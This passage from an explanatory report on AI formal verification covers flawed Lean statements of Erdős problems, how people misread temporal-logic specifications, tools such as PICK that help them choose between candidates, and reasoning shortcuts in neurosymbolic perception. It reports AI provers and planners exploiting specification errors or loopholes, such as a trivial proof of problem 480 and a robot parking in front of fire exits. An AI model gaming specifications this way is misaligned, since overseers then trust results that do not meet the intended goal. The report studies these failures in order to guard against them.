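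In 252 of these errors, the original text was clear but the Lean translation was wrong. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial an infinite list of coefficients, which are zero beyond the highest power. Because zero is even, no polynomial could satisfy the definition. Another 23 errors came from conventions that the original text left unstated, and 16 came from the original text itself.

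An audit of 100 statements that weren't open problems found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. A developer should worry most about statements that are too weak, because a proof of one looks like a success.

AI provers have settled several statements of this kind. According to the mathematician John Baez, Harmonic's system Aristotle found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formalisation. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told a Lean forum that Aristotle had also proved problem 124. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for an expert to confirm the formal statement before anyone got excited. The statement turned out to contain an unintended extra condition, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Erdős had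 omitted a key condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem, and without that condition the problem follows from a known result.

Problem 728 originally had an easy answer because its statement lacked one condition. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. Both a and b must be larger than εn, for a small number ε, and a + b must exceed n by more than C log n. If a = b = n, both products equal n! × n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large enough. The corrected statement also requires a + b to exceed n by less than a larger multiple of log n, which rules out this answer for large n.

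*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first AI proof, announced on 4 January 2026, settled one interpretation of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that one. Aristotle produced another proof two days later, and mathematicians then considered the problem solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly.

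*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that solved nine of the 353 formalised Erdős problems it attempted. For two of these, its first proofs used an unintended meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. The researchers corrected the statements, and the system solved both problems again. It also solved a real-number version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green. Green explained that he had meant complex numbers, for which the answer turned out to be no.

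The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. As a safeguard, it first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of its sequence. People then reviewed the statements it had proved and found all 44 correctly formalised. However, according to *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses conjectures from the same encyclopedia as a benchmark, some of its own statements are probably wrong, and those are likely to be easier to settle.

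If faulty statements are easier to solve than correct ones, they will be overrepresented among the problems an AI solves. Suppose 30 of 1,000 formalised problems contain an error that makes them easy, and an AI solves 80% of those but only 2.5% of the other 970. It then solves about 24 of each kind, so about half of the solved problems are faulty even though only 3% of all the problems were. Consistent with this, *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting AI proofs and disproofs across its collection mainly reveals faulty statements.

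The collection also shows how people can check statements early. In 2026, mathematicians used its existing statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, to confirm a counterexample. Contributors had written and reviewed the statement before the counterexample appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the result.

### Why strong optimisation makes omissions worse

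A mathematician can correct a faulty statement and run the prover again, but the hospital may not discover the gap in its specification until people can't get out of a burning building. How likely this is depends partly on how extensively the robot's planning software searches.

Suppose 1% of the places where the specification allows the robot to wait obstruct a fire exit. A robot that chooses among the allowed places at random will obstruct an exit one time in a hundred. But few people walk through a fire exit on an ordinary day, so the world model predicts the lowest chance of a collision there. A planner that picks the place with the fewest expected collisions will therefore obstruct an exit every time, so the same omission in the specification matters a hundred times as often.

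An omission can also be too rare to show up until the search becomes large. If a fraction p of the permitted plans exploit it, a search through n random plans will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each plan independently has a probability of 0.0001 of meeting the specification without being what people want. The chance of finding at least one such plan is about 0.1% among ten plans and 99.995% among 100,000. If such plans also score better than the intended ones, a planner that examines 100,000 plans will almost always choose one, while tests with a weaker planner that examines only ten would probably have found nothing wrong.

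Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simple substitute for "harm", such as collisions, may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it when a system optimises for the substitute. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

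Developers can reduce the pressure by setting a limit instead of a score. A robot that only has to stay below a 1% chance of a collision gains nothing from lowering the risk further. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that can, at least in theory, be satisfied completely. But the hospital also wants quick deliveries, so the planner will look for faster routes and waiting places that the specification permits. If the space in front of an exit is closest to the lifts, the robot may still wait there.

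Another option is a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. The hospital could allow the robot to park only in 12 marked bays. Staff would not have to imagine every place where a parked robot might cause harm. A fire officer could inspect the bays in an afternoon, and a checker could confirm that the planner never parks the robot outside them. The robot still has to brake for people anywhere, including in front of an exit, so the rule needs an exception for short stops. Somebody has to decide how long those stops can be.

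## How well people read formal specifications and rules

Plans for formal safety arguments often assume that a trained person can review a long specification by reading its text. Robotics researchers have made the same assumption for years. Many recommend temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when, because they consider it readable, unlike a neural network. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of readability. Three cited research on how people understand explanations, and none had people other than its own authors interpret the formulas.

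### From reading a formula to judging it

Siu and colleagues quote one formula from this literature that looks fairly simple. It uses signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that change over time:

(φ₁ and φ₂) or (not φ₁ and φ₃), where

- φ₁ = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473,490] (v ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)

G means that a condition holds at every moment in the interval, and F means that it holds at one moment or more. In words, a machine can satisfy the formula in either of two ways:

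- z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, and v is at least 3.31 from time 473 to time 490.
- z reaches 1.69 at least once between times 470 and 491, and y is below 10.54 at least once between times 473 and 491.

Negation is easy to get wrong. The negation of "always below 1.69" is "at least once not below 1.69", but many readers will think it is "never below 1.69".

Even a perfect translation doesn't tell the reader whether a machine that obeys the formula is safe. Suppose the hospital robot has the rule "Reach the ward within 300 seconds, and stay at least 1.5 metres from everyone for the first 200 seconds." The rule is easy to understand, and a reader who imagines an ordinary delivery will see nothing wrong with it. But the robot could hit somebody after 250 seconds and still obey it. Before approving a specification, a reviewer has to check that it rules out every harmful behaviour.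 Even a robot that can only wait or move in four directions on a grid has 5³⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves, or nearly 10²¹.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues tested this kind of judgement on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 game positions, drawn at random from 60, with a specification for the blue team in a game of capture the flag. Blue had to avoid the red players, who never moved, and bring a flag home. Participants chose among three answers:

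- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy it.
- Some plan satisfies it but loses.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a participant who approved every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%.

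More often than not, participants approved both the valid specifications and those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety review, people with this habit would approve the flawed specifications that the review is supposed to catch.

Adding reviewers may not help. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a faulty specification, independently of the others. At least two out of three will notice it only 35% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than a single reviewer. If one objection is enough to block approval, the three will catch 78% of faulty specifications, but they will also block more good ones.

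Familiarity with formal methods improved scores only modestly but had a clearer effect on confidence. The 13 participants familiar with these methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence was little help in judging whether an answer was correct.

The format of the specification made no significant difference either. Some participants saw the raw formula, others an indented English translation, and others a decision tree, which leads the reader through a series of yes-or-no conditions. People preferred the English text but did not score significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. The specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Within this range, length had no significant effect, although people gave slightly more wrong answers on longer ones.

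Earlier research on Z, another specification language, also suggests that people recognise notation more reliably than they work out its consequences. According to Siu and colleagues, students in a 2014 study interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete descriptions of operations only 63% of the time. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists often relied on habits from everyday language, especially when a formula mentioned familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

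### Drawing examples before deciding

People might do better if they had to work through examples. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Siu co-wrote, tested this with 55 adults and a similar game. An agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. Participants answered yes or no to whether each of ten specifications, 43 to 97 symbols long, guaranteed a win, so guessing would give 50%.

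A control group judged whether specifications were valid without drawing anything. Everyone else had to draw routes on the map first. They needed three routes that obeyed the specification and won before they could call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before they could call it invalid. For some of these participants, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

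| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The scores exclude eight participants who gave up.

Many participants misjudged what the specification permitted. Without feedback, 34% of the routes they drew broke it. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. A faulty specification usually permits many good outcomes, so people who see three of them may take them as evidence that the specification is valid.

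One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal'". This person first looked for a way the robot could obey every rule and still get caught, then checked that it would reach the goal in time. The study didn't train participants to look for such cases, but Hurley and colleagues suggest doing so. They also suggest testing lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally.

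Unlike in the earlier experiment, participants showed no significant tendency to do worse on invalid specifications, and familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference. The higher average score doesn't show that participants understood more, because they chose between two answers instead of three.

### Words that mean something else

Some mistakes come from particular parts of the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study them after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist explained linear temporal logic incorrectly. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed. Linear temporal logic describes a sequence of moments with a few operators:

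- G x: x holds at every moment from now on.
- F x: x holds now or at some later moment.
- X x: x holds at the next moment.
- x U y: y holds now or later, and x holds at every moment before that.

Greenman and colleagues used a first round with 90 students to find promising questions, then gave translation tasks to three more groups. Most of the questions were about panels of coloured lights.

| Group | Wrong when explaining a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
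|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |

The researchers answered only a few questions each, so their figures are less certain. Every group found writing harder than reading. This is encouraging for plans in which AI writes the formulas and people check them, but reading errors still accumulate over many formulas. If a reviewer has a 15% chance of misreading each formula, and the errors are independent, the chance of reading 40 formulas correctly is 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.15%. Real errors probably cluster on the harder formulas, which would make reading all 40 correctly more likely.

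A common mistake in the study was overlooking the need for the operator G, which means "always". Without a G in front, the formula "alarm → F stopped" applies only to the opening moment, so the robot may ignore an alarm that starts ten seconds later. Several people read such formulas as permanent rules, as if the robot had to stop whenever the alarm sounded, and many others left out the G when they wrote their own.

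People also misread "until". In English, "wait until a nurse arrives" doesn't imply that a nurse will arrive. In linear temporal logic, the same rule written with the "until" operator, U, is false if no nurse ever comes. Nearly half of the 57 students missed this when they explained formulas, as did two of the researchers. A reviewer with this misconception might accept a proof without noticing that it guarantees a nurse will arrive, perhaps only because the world model assumes one will.

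Replacing symbols with English words doesn't remove the problem. Many of the students used a version of the logic that writes the operators as words such as "always" and "until". Its word for X, the next-state operator, was "after", which misled some students because it suggests any later time. The course later changed it to "next_state", and the answers appeared to improve.

### Rules that people apply to one case at a time

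Rules without a time element may be easier to understand. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested people on logic programs, which consist of facts and if-then rules. Participants could not work out one relation from examples alone, but they applied it correctly after seeing the rules that a machine-learning program had found. How well people understood a program depended on how complex it was and whether its concepts had meaningful names, such as "parent" rather than "p1".

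Rules can also make people worse at a task. In a 2021 study of simple two-player games, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues gave some players a strategy that a program had learned. These players did better than those who taught themselves if the strategy was simple enough to learn and easy enough to carry out in their heads. Otherwise, they did worse. Lage and colleagues (2019) found that people took longer to use larger sets of if-then rules, and that newly defined intermediate concepts slowed them down the most.

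A safety specification with many defined terms could have both drawbacks. However, these experiments mostly measured whether people could apply rules to a given case. A reviewer approving a specification has to think of cases that nobody has supplied, which participants in the capture-the-flag study found so hard.

### Letting a program choose the cases

A program can search for revealing cases and leave people to judge them. Lahiri's TiCoder does this for code. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. TiCoder picks tests that some candidates pass and others fail, asks the user whether each test's expected result is right, and discards candidates that conflict with the answer.

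Suppose a user asks TiCoder for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. The lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 make a useful test because some candidate programs return 2 once and others return it twice. If the user says that "2, 2" is wrong, TiCoder removes the programs that keep duplicates. The user doesn't have to read any of the programs or think of the edge case.

In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort. The improvement is large, but the group was small and the benchmark problems were short.

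Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), extend the idea from code to formal rules. Their tool, PICK, works with any notation in which a program can decide whether two rules are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a case that one accepts and the other rejects. It follows these steps:

1. The user describes a rule in ordinary language, and an AI model writes several formal candidates, typically about four.
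2. PICK finds cases on which the candidates disagree and shows them in pairs.
3. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it as unsure. If the user accepts a case, every candidate that allows it gains an upvote and every other candidate gains a downvote. If the user rejects it, the candidates that allow it gain a downvote.
4. PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes. It stops when one candidate with enough upvotes remains, or none at all.

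A rejection never produces an upvote, so a candidate cannot win merely because the user disliked everything else.

Prasad and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a user who wants a pattern for Unix file paths. An AI model has written four patterns, called A to D here.

| Case | User's answer | Patterns that allow it | Downvotes so far (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | Accept | A and D | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
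| `../a/` | Accept | B and D | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| `/a` | Accept | A and D | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| `//` | Reject | A | 2, 2, 3, 0 |

Pattern C drops out after the second case, B after the third and A after the fourth. Pattern D remains, with three upvotes and no downvotes. The user has answered four questions about short strings and did not need to look at any of the patterns.

With a limit of one downvote, two answers would have been enough. The limit of two protects against mistakes. If the user had wrongly rejected `../a/`, D would have received a downvote but would not have been eliminated. In early trials with a limit of one, many participants eliminated every candidate. This happened less often after the researchers raised the limit to two.

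### How well PICK worked

Prasad and colleagues recruited online workers with some programming experience. They compared three groups of 50 on regular expressions (patterns that describe permitted strings of text) and access policies (rules for who may do what with a document or a computer). One group picked from a list of candidates without help. The other two used PICK, one with the list in view and one without it.

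| Task | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to financial and legal documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to students' grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

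PICK users did better on every task. The difference was not statistically significant for variable names or for firewalls and servers, and for clock times and grades it was significant in only one of the two PICK groups. Seeing the list made no significant difference.

The task about words shows how a well-chosen example can help. Without PICK, 19 of 50 people chose an expression that rejects every word with an odd number of letters. The three-letter word "aba" exposes this error, but few of them seem to have thought of an example like it. Experience didn't help much, as none of the 13 people in this group who regularly used regular expressions got both this task and the one about dates right.

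The dates task comes closest to a safety reviewer's worst situation, because all the candidates were wrong. Without PICK, 32 of 50 people chose one anyway. About two thirds of PICK users correctly eliminated them all. Some of that success may come from a general tendency to reject, since PICK users in the access-policy study were also two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every candidate, including the correct one. For safety, rejecting a correct specification is usually a better error than adopting a subtly wrong one, because a hospital that has no specification knows it has more work to do and may not notice a wrong one until somebody gets hurt.

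For linear temporal logic, the researchers reused tasks from Greenman and colleagues and a later study. The candidate formulas included wrong ones that trained people had written. Fifty online workers with no training in the logic used PICK without seeing the formulas and chose correctly 56% of the time. Trained participants in the two earlier studies had written correct formulas for the same tasks 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison favours PICK because its users chose from a list that contained the right answer, while the trained participants had to write it. The result still shows that people can help select a formula they can't read.

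The number of questions stayed manageable. The people who reached the right formula needed a median of 8 questions with three candidate formulas, 16 with seven and 14 with nine.

### Choosing among millions of formulas

Four candidates from a language model may all be wrong. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, instead start from every formula up to a certain size, sometimes about five million. Their program compares its best guess with another formula and asks about a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids. Either answer rules out at least one of the two, along with every other formula that disagrees with the answer.

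In one example, the user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up another. At one stage, the program's candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup at some point. The program asks the user whether the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver is acceptable. The formula allows this sequence, but the user rejects it because the robot picked up two objects in a row. The program then switches to a rival formula, which is correct.

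A program can search millions of formulas with few questions because each answer can rule out a large share of them. If every answer ruled out half, 20 answers would single out one formula among a million. In all 180 runs of Roy and Huang's experiments, the program found the target formula or one that no possible sequence of events could distinguish from it. On average it needed 16.2 answers when any sequence was allowed, and 12.5 in simulated environments such as an office or a taxi service. These totals usually include answers about ten sequences that the program chose at random at the start.

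The program had to compare its guess with every remaining rival to achieve this. When it checked only the three highest-ranked rivals, it succeeded in just 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the simulated environments, depending on how it ranked the rivals. Sixty random tests per formula exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas. Most of the wrong formulas disagreed with the target only in situations that random behaviour seldom produces. A planner that searches for such situations might reach them much more often.

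These experiments replaced people with a simulated user that always answered correctly according to the target formula. In Roy and Huang's procedure, a single wrong answer permanently removes the right formula. If a person gets 5% of the questions wrong, the chance of answering 16 without an error is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. PICK's limit of two downvotes would be one remedy, but it would require more questions.

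Users can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "a delivery must follow every pickup". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which candidate formulas to compare first. When it used wrong hints to exclude formulas, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

The search can find the right formula only if that formula fits within the program's size limit, which the researchers set just above the target's size. When they raised the limit by one, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas and took over a minute. The largest targets had seven parts, counting each operator and each basic condition as one. A specification for a hospital robot would need far more parts, although engineers could try to learn it one rule at a time.

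### Questions that never come up

The questions in both PICK and Roy and Huang's program are about differences between candidates, so they can't reveal an omission that all the candidates share. Suppose an AI model writes four specifications for the hospital robot, all about collisions. They may differ on whether a light touch from a trolley counts, and the nurses' answers will settle that. But none of the questions will be about a robot that blocks a fire exit, because all four specifications allow it. Candidates are likely to share an omission whenever they come from one model and one short description.

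PICK offers some protection because users can add their own cases, and the AI model can suggest cases it identifies as interesting even if they don't separate the candidates. Once only one candidate remains, PICK could also keep showing examples of what that candidate permits and forbids. Hurley and colleagues suggest using signal temporal logic, which can measure how narrowly a behaviour satisfies a rule, to show reviewers a variety of behaviours that only just comply. If the rule set a minimum distance of 1.5 metres, for instance, reviewers might see a robot pass somebody at 1.51 metres. Hurley and colleagues have not tested whether this improves people's judgement.

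The cases also have to be easy to judge. A request to open a document is short even when the access policy runs to hundreds of lines. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries because a user can't tell whether an answer is right without checking it against the data. Many safety questions are also hard to judge. A nurse can say at once whether a robot may stop in a doorway, but she would have to follow all six robots to judge ten minutes of their movement. An example would not be enough for her to judge a 0.1% chance of a collision.

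None of these experiments tested the people who would approve a safety-critical system, who would have months of training and work at their own pace. Most participants were students, online workers or volunteers who had learned the notation or the task within the hour, and their mistakes cost them a few dollars at most. Professional reviewers might do better, although the experienced participants in the capture-the-flag study were overconfident, which is some reason to doubt it. Professionals would also have to read specifications much longer than 97 symbols, and none of these experiments measured how quickly accuracy falls as specifications get that long.

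Reviewers could choose some of their cases from the system's planned actions. A nurse who sees on a map that the planner's top-ranked parking place is in front of the fire exit will object immediately, even if no specification mentions the exit and the candidates don't differ on it.

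## Connecting symbols to the things they stand for

The nurse can object to a parking place on a map because she knows which door the mark stands for. A proof checker works only with the symbols, so it would still accept the hospital robot's safety proof if somebody replaced every "person" with "P17" or swapped "person" and "trolley" throughout.

A symbol is grounded when it is linked to the thing it stands for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system with ungrounded symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters. In the hospital robot, a camera and a neural network provide the link for the symbol "person", so the safety guarantee depends on what that network responds to.

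### The wheelchair users

Suppose the engineers measured the detector's miss rate of 0.0005 in trials with staff who walked past the robot. In the hospital, the detector works just as well for everyone on foot, but it misses every wheelchair user, and they are 5% of the people the robot meets. The rest of the model is correct. The true miss rate is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.050475,

and the chance of a collision at one crossing is

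0.2 × 0.050475 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000505.

If the 200 crossings in a day are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − 0.000505)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The certified figure was 0.1%, below the hospital's limit of 1%. But the robot hits someone every ten days on average, almost always a wheelchair user.

Every line of the proof is still valid, and the symbols are as readable as before. The product of 0.2, 0.0005 and 0.05 is still five in a million, the union bound still holds, and 0.1% is still less than 1%. But the premise that the detector misses a person with probability 0.0005 is true only if "person" means someone on foot. Reading the proof more carefully wouldn't reveal this mistake, because a reader gives "person" its ordinary meaning and has no reason to suspect that the detector responds to something narrower.

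### Networks that supply the symbols

The robot's detector and its safety rules form a simple neurosymbolic system, in which a neural network turns images or other raw data into symbols and a logic program reasons with them. People can read the rules in such a system, and a program can guarantee that the output obeys them.

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a programming language for systems of this kind. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain it with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. For one camera image, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that require the car to stop. If the two concepts are independent, only "neither" lets the car go, so

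P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

During training, developers usually tell the system only the correct action, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. If the correct action is "stop", training adjusts the network to raise the score for "stop" above 0.92. Raising "red light" from 0.9 to 0.95 gives 0.96, but so does raising "pedestrian" from 0.2 to 0.6. The training signal is the same whichever of the two is in the image.

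A probabilistic logic shield, which Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues published in 2023, uses similar reasoning to correct an AI's choice of actions. It multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the hospital robot's controller would drive on with probability 0.8 and stop with probability 0.2, and the rules forbid driving on when a person is ahead. If the detector gives "person" a probability of 0.9, driving on gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and stopping keeps its weight of 0.2. After rescaling, the robot drives on with probability 0.29. If the person ahead uses a wheelchair and the detector gives "person" a probability of only 0.01, the shield still applies its rule correctly, but the robot drives on with probability 0.80.

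### Right answers from wrong concepts

The wheelchair failure came from trials that left out a group of people, but a network can also learn the wrong meanings from training data that leave nothing out. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

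Suppose the car's network has learned to report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever it sees a red light. Under the original rule this never causes an error. The developers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

| In the image | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
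|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops, correctly | Stops, but should go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops, correctly | Goes, but should stop |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |

No test of the car's actions could have revealed the swap, even if the test set included every combination. The car's explanations would have attributed a stop for a pedestrian to a red light, but someone would have had to compare them with the images to notice the error. Formal verification would also miss the swap. If engineers use this network to define "pedestrian" in the property "the vehicle always stops for pedestrians", a successful proof would show only that the vehicle always stops for red lights.

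Swapping the two concepts is one of many shortcuts here. The car must stop in three of the four situations, and the network could label each of these as any of the three without changing the action. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 consistent assignments, of which 26 are wrong. In one of the wrong assignments, the network labels every situation that requires a stop as a red light.

A developer who needs only the car's actions, under the same rule and in the same conditions, can ignore shortcuts. As Marconato and colleagues point out in the 2025 overview, the actions are just as accurate with a shortcut as without one, and they still obey the rules as applied to the reported concepts. Shortcuts are more likely to matter in a safety case, because its claims usually mention pedestrians and engineers tend to reuse components.

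### When the rules settle the meanings

Sometimes the labels and rules leave only one possible interpretation. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone, and the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data rules this out. The network must now read 5 as 5, so it must also read 4 as 4 and 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

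According to the theory that Marconato and colleagues review, a network is certain to learn the right concepts if all of these conditions hold:

- Each input determines which concepts are present, and the concepts determine the label.
- The rules are correct.
- Every wrong way of translating the true concepts into reported ones gets at least one label in the training data wrong.
- The network can't do as well by hedging between concepts that lead to different labels as it can by committing to the right ones. DeepProbLog meets this condition.
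- The network fits the labels as well as possible, given unlimited data.

The conclusion covers only the kinds of input that occur in training. If no wheelchair users appear there, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that can test the third condition before anyone trains a network, by searching for alternative meanings. In the paper's example, a network has to match four outputs to the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and the second and third to do the same. The program finds eight possible matchings. Identifying the first output as 0 leaves two, and also identifying the second as 1 leaves only the correct one.

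Simpler tests can miss an ambiguity. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks this rule, so a test that tries only swaps would miss the ambiguity. But replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 preserves the rule, so there are three possible ways to match the outputs to the digits.

The program needs the intended matching as an input, so it can't discover what the symbols ought to mean. The check is also hard in general. Finding one alternative matching is enough to prove that the rules are ambiguous, but no known method can always rule out every alternative quickly.

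The choice of formal description can also make the check give wrong results. Takemura and colleagues analyse the alternatives using a definition of symmetry that assumes all outputs take values from one list, but many benchmarks mix lists of different lengths, such as colours and shapes. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) shows that padding these lists to equal length to fit the definition makes the analysis classify 90.91% of pairs of solutions on a benchmark of rendered objects as unexplained by symmetry, when the correct figure is 0%. The order in which a configuration file lists the attributes also changes which pairs the analysis flags.

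Under a definition that allows for different lists, Xu's theory predicted where trained networks would fail. In arithmetic tasks with handwritten digits, all 94 observed shortcuts occurred where a product was zero. If one digit is 0, the other can be anything, so the label provides no information about it. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, every shortcut moved to cases involving 7.

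### How well the remedies work

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using all possible pairs. Depending on the method, 83% to 100% of the networks that predicted the sums almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. None did when they had to process each digit separately, because they could no longer mix information from the two images.

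Separate processing did not stop DeepProbLog from misidentifying the digits when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs. It scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both false alarms and misses.) Adding some digit labels and two training penalties raised the scores to 95.4 for sums and 96.2 for digits. In another test, training on both sums and products gave a digit score of 99.8, compared with 0.0 for sums alone and 37.6 for products alone.

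Real driving scenes were harder. Each image in the BDD-OIA dataset has labels for four actions, such as stopping and turning left, and for 21 concepts.

| Training of DeepProbLog | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty that spreads predictions across concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With concept labels and the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

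Concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. A developer who judged the system by its actions alone would have chosen the version with worse concepts. Even with concept labels, the network failed to separate the concepts for turning left, because the people who labelled the images had often marked these concepts absent when they were present.

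More recent methods try to use fewer labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* describes one that needs one labelled example per concept to choose between interpretations that fit the rules equally well. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) report significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks when each output of the network corresponds to exactly one logical statement. But on BDD-OIA, the 2025 overview gives results for four remedies, including concept labels, and none of them prevented all shortcuts.

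If developers can't remove a shortcut, they may still be able to detect it. A method called bears trains several networks to predict the labels correctly while disagreeing as much as possible about the concepts. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. One might report a red light where another reports a pedestrian, but all of them would agree about green lights. The disagreement shows which concepts the rules don't determine, so people can label those first.

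An auditor could also look at what the network responds to and rename its outputs to match. This works if the labels "red light" and "pedestrian" have been swapped, but not if the network reports "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, because renaming an output can't separate the two cases.

### What a program can check about perception

Programs can already prove that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and reports a person if the total is above zero. If no pixel changes by more than 0.005 and the sizes of the weights add up to 400, the total changes by at most 0.005 × 400 = 2. An image of a nurse that scores 3 will therefore still score at least 1, and the detector will still report a person. For a real network, a verifier uses the limits on each layer's inputs to calculate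 limits on its outputs, as it does for neural certificates.

The same proof works for an image of a wheelchair user that scores −3, and shows that the detector reliably misses her, including in slightly dimmer light. The verifier can't classify this as a failure until somebody labels the image "person". It also can't prove that the detector recognises everybody, because nobody has formally defined the set of all images that show a person.

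A program can also check calibration, or whether the detector's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose the detector gives "person" a probability of 0.1% in each of 100,000 images, and 100 of them show a wheelchair user while the rest show no people. The detector is perfectly calibrated on these images but misses every wheelchair user. Testing it separately on wheelchair users would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to do so.

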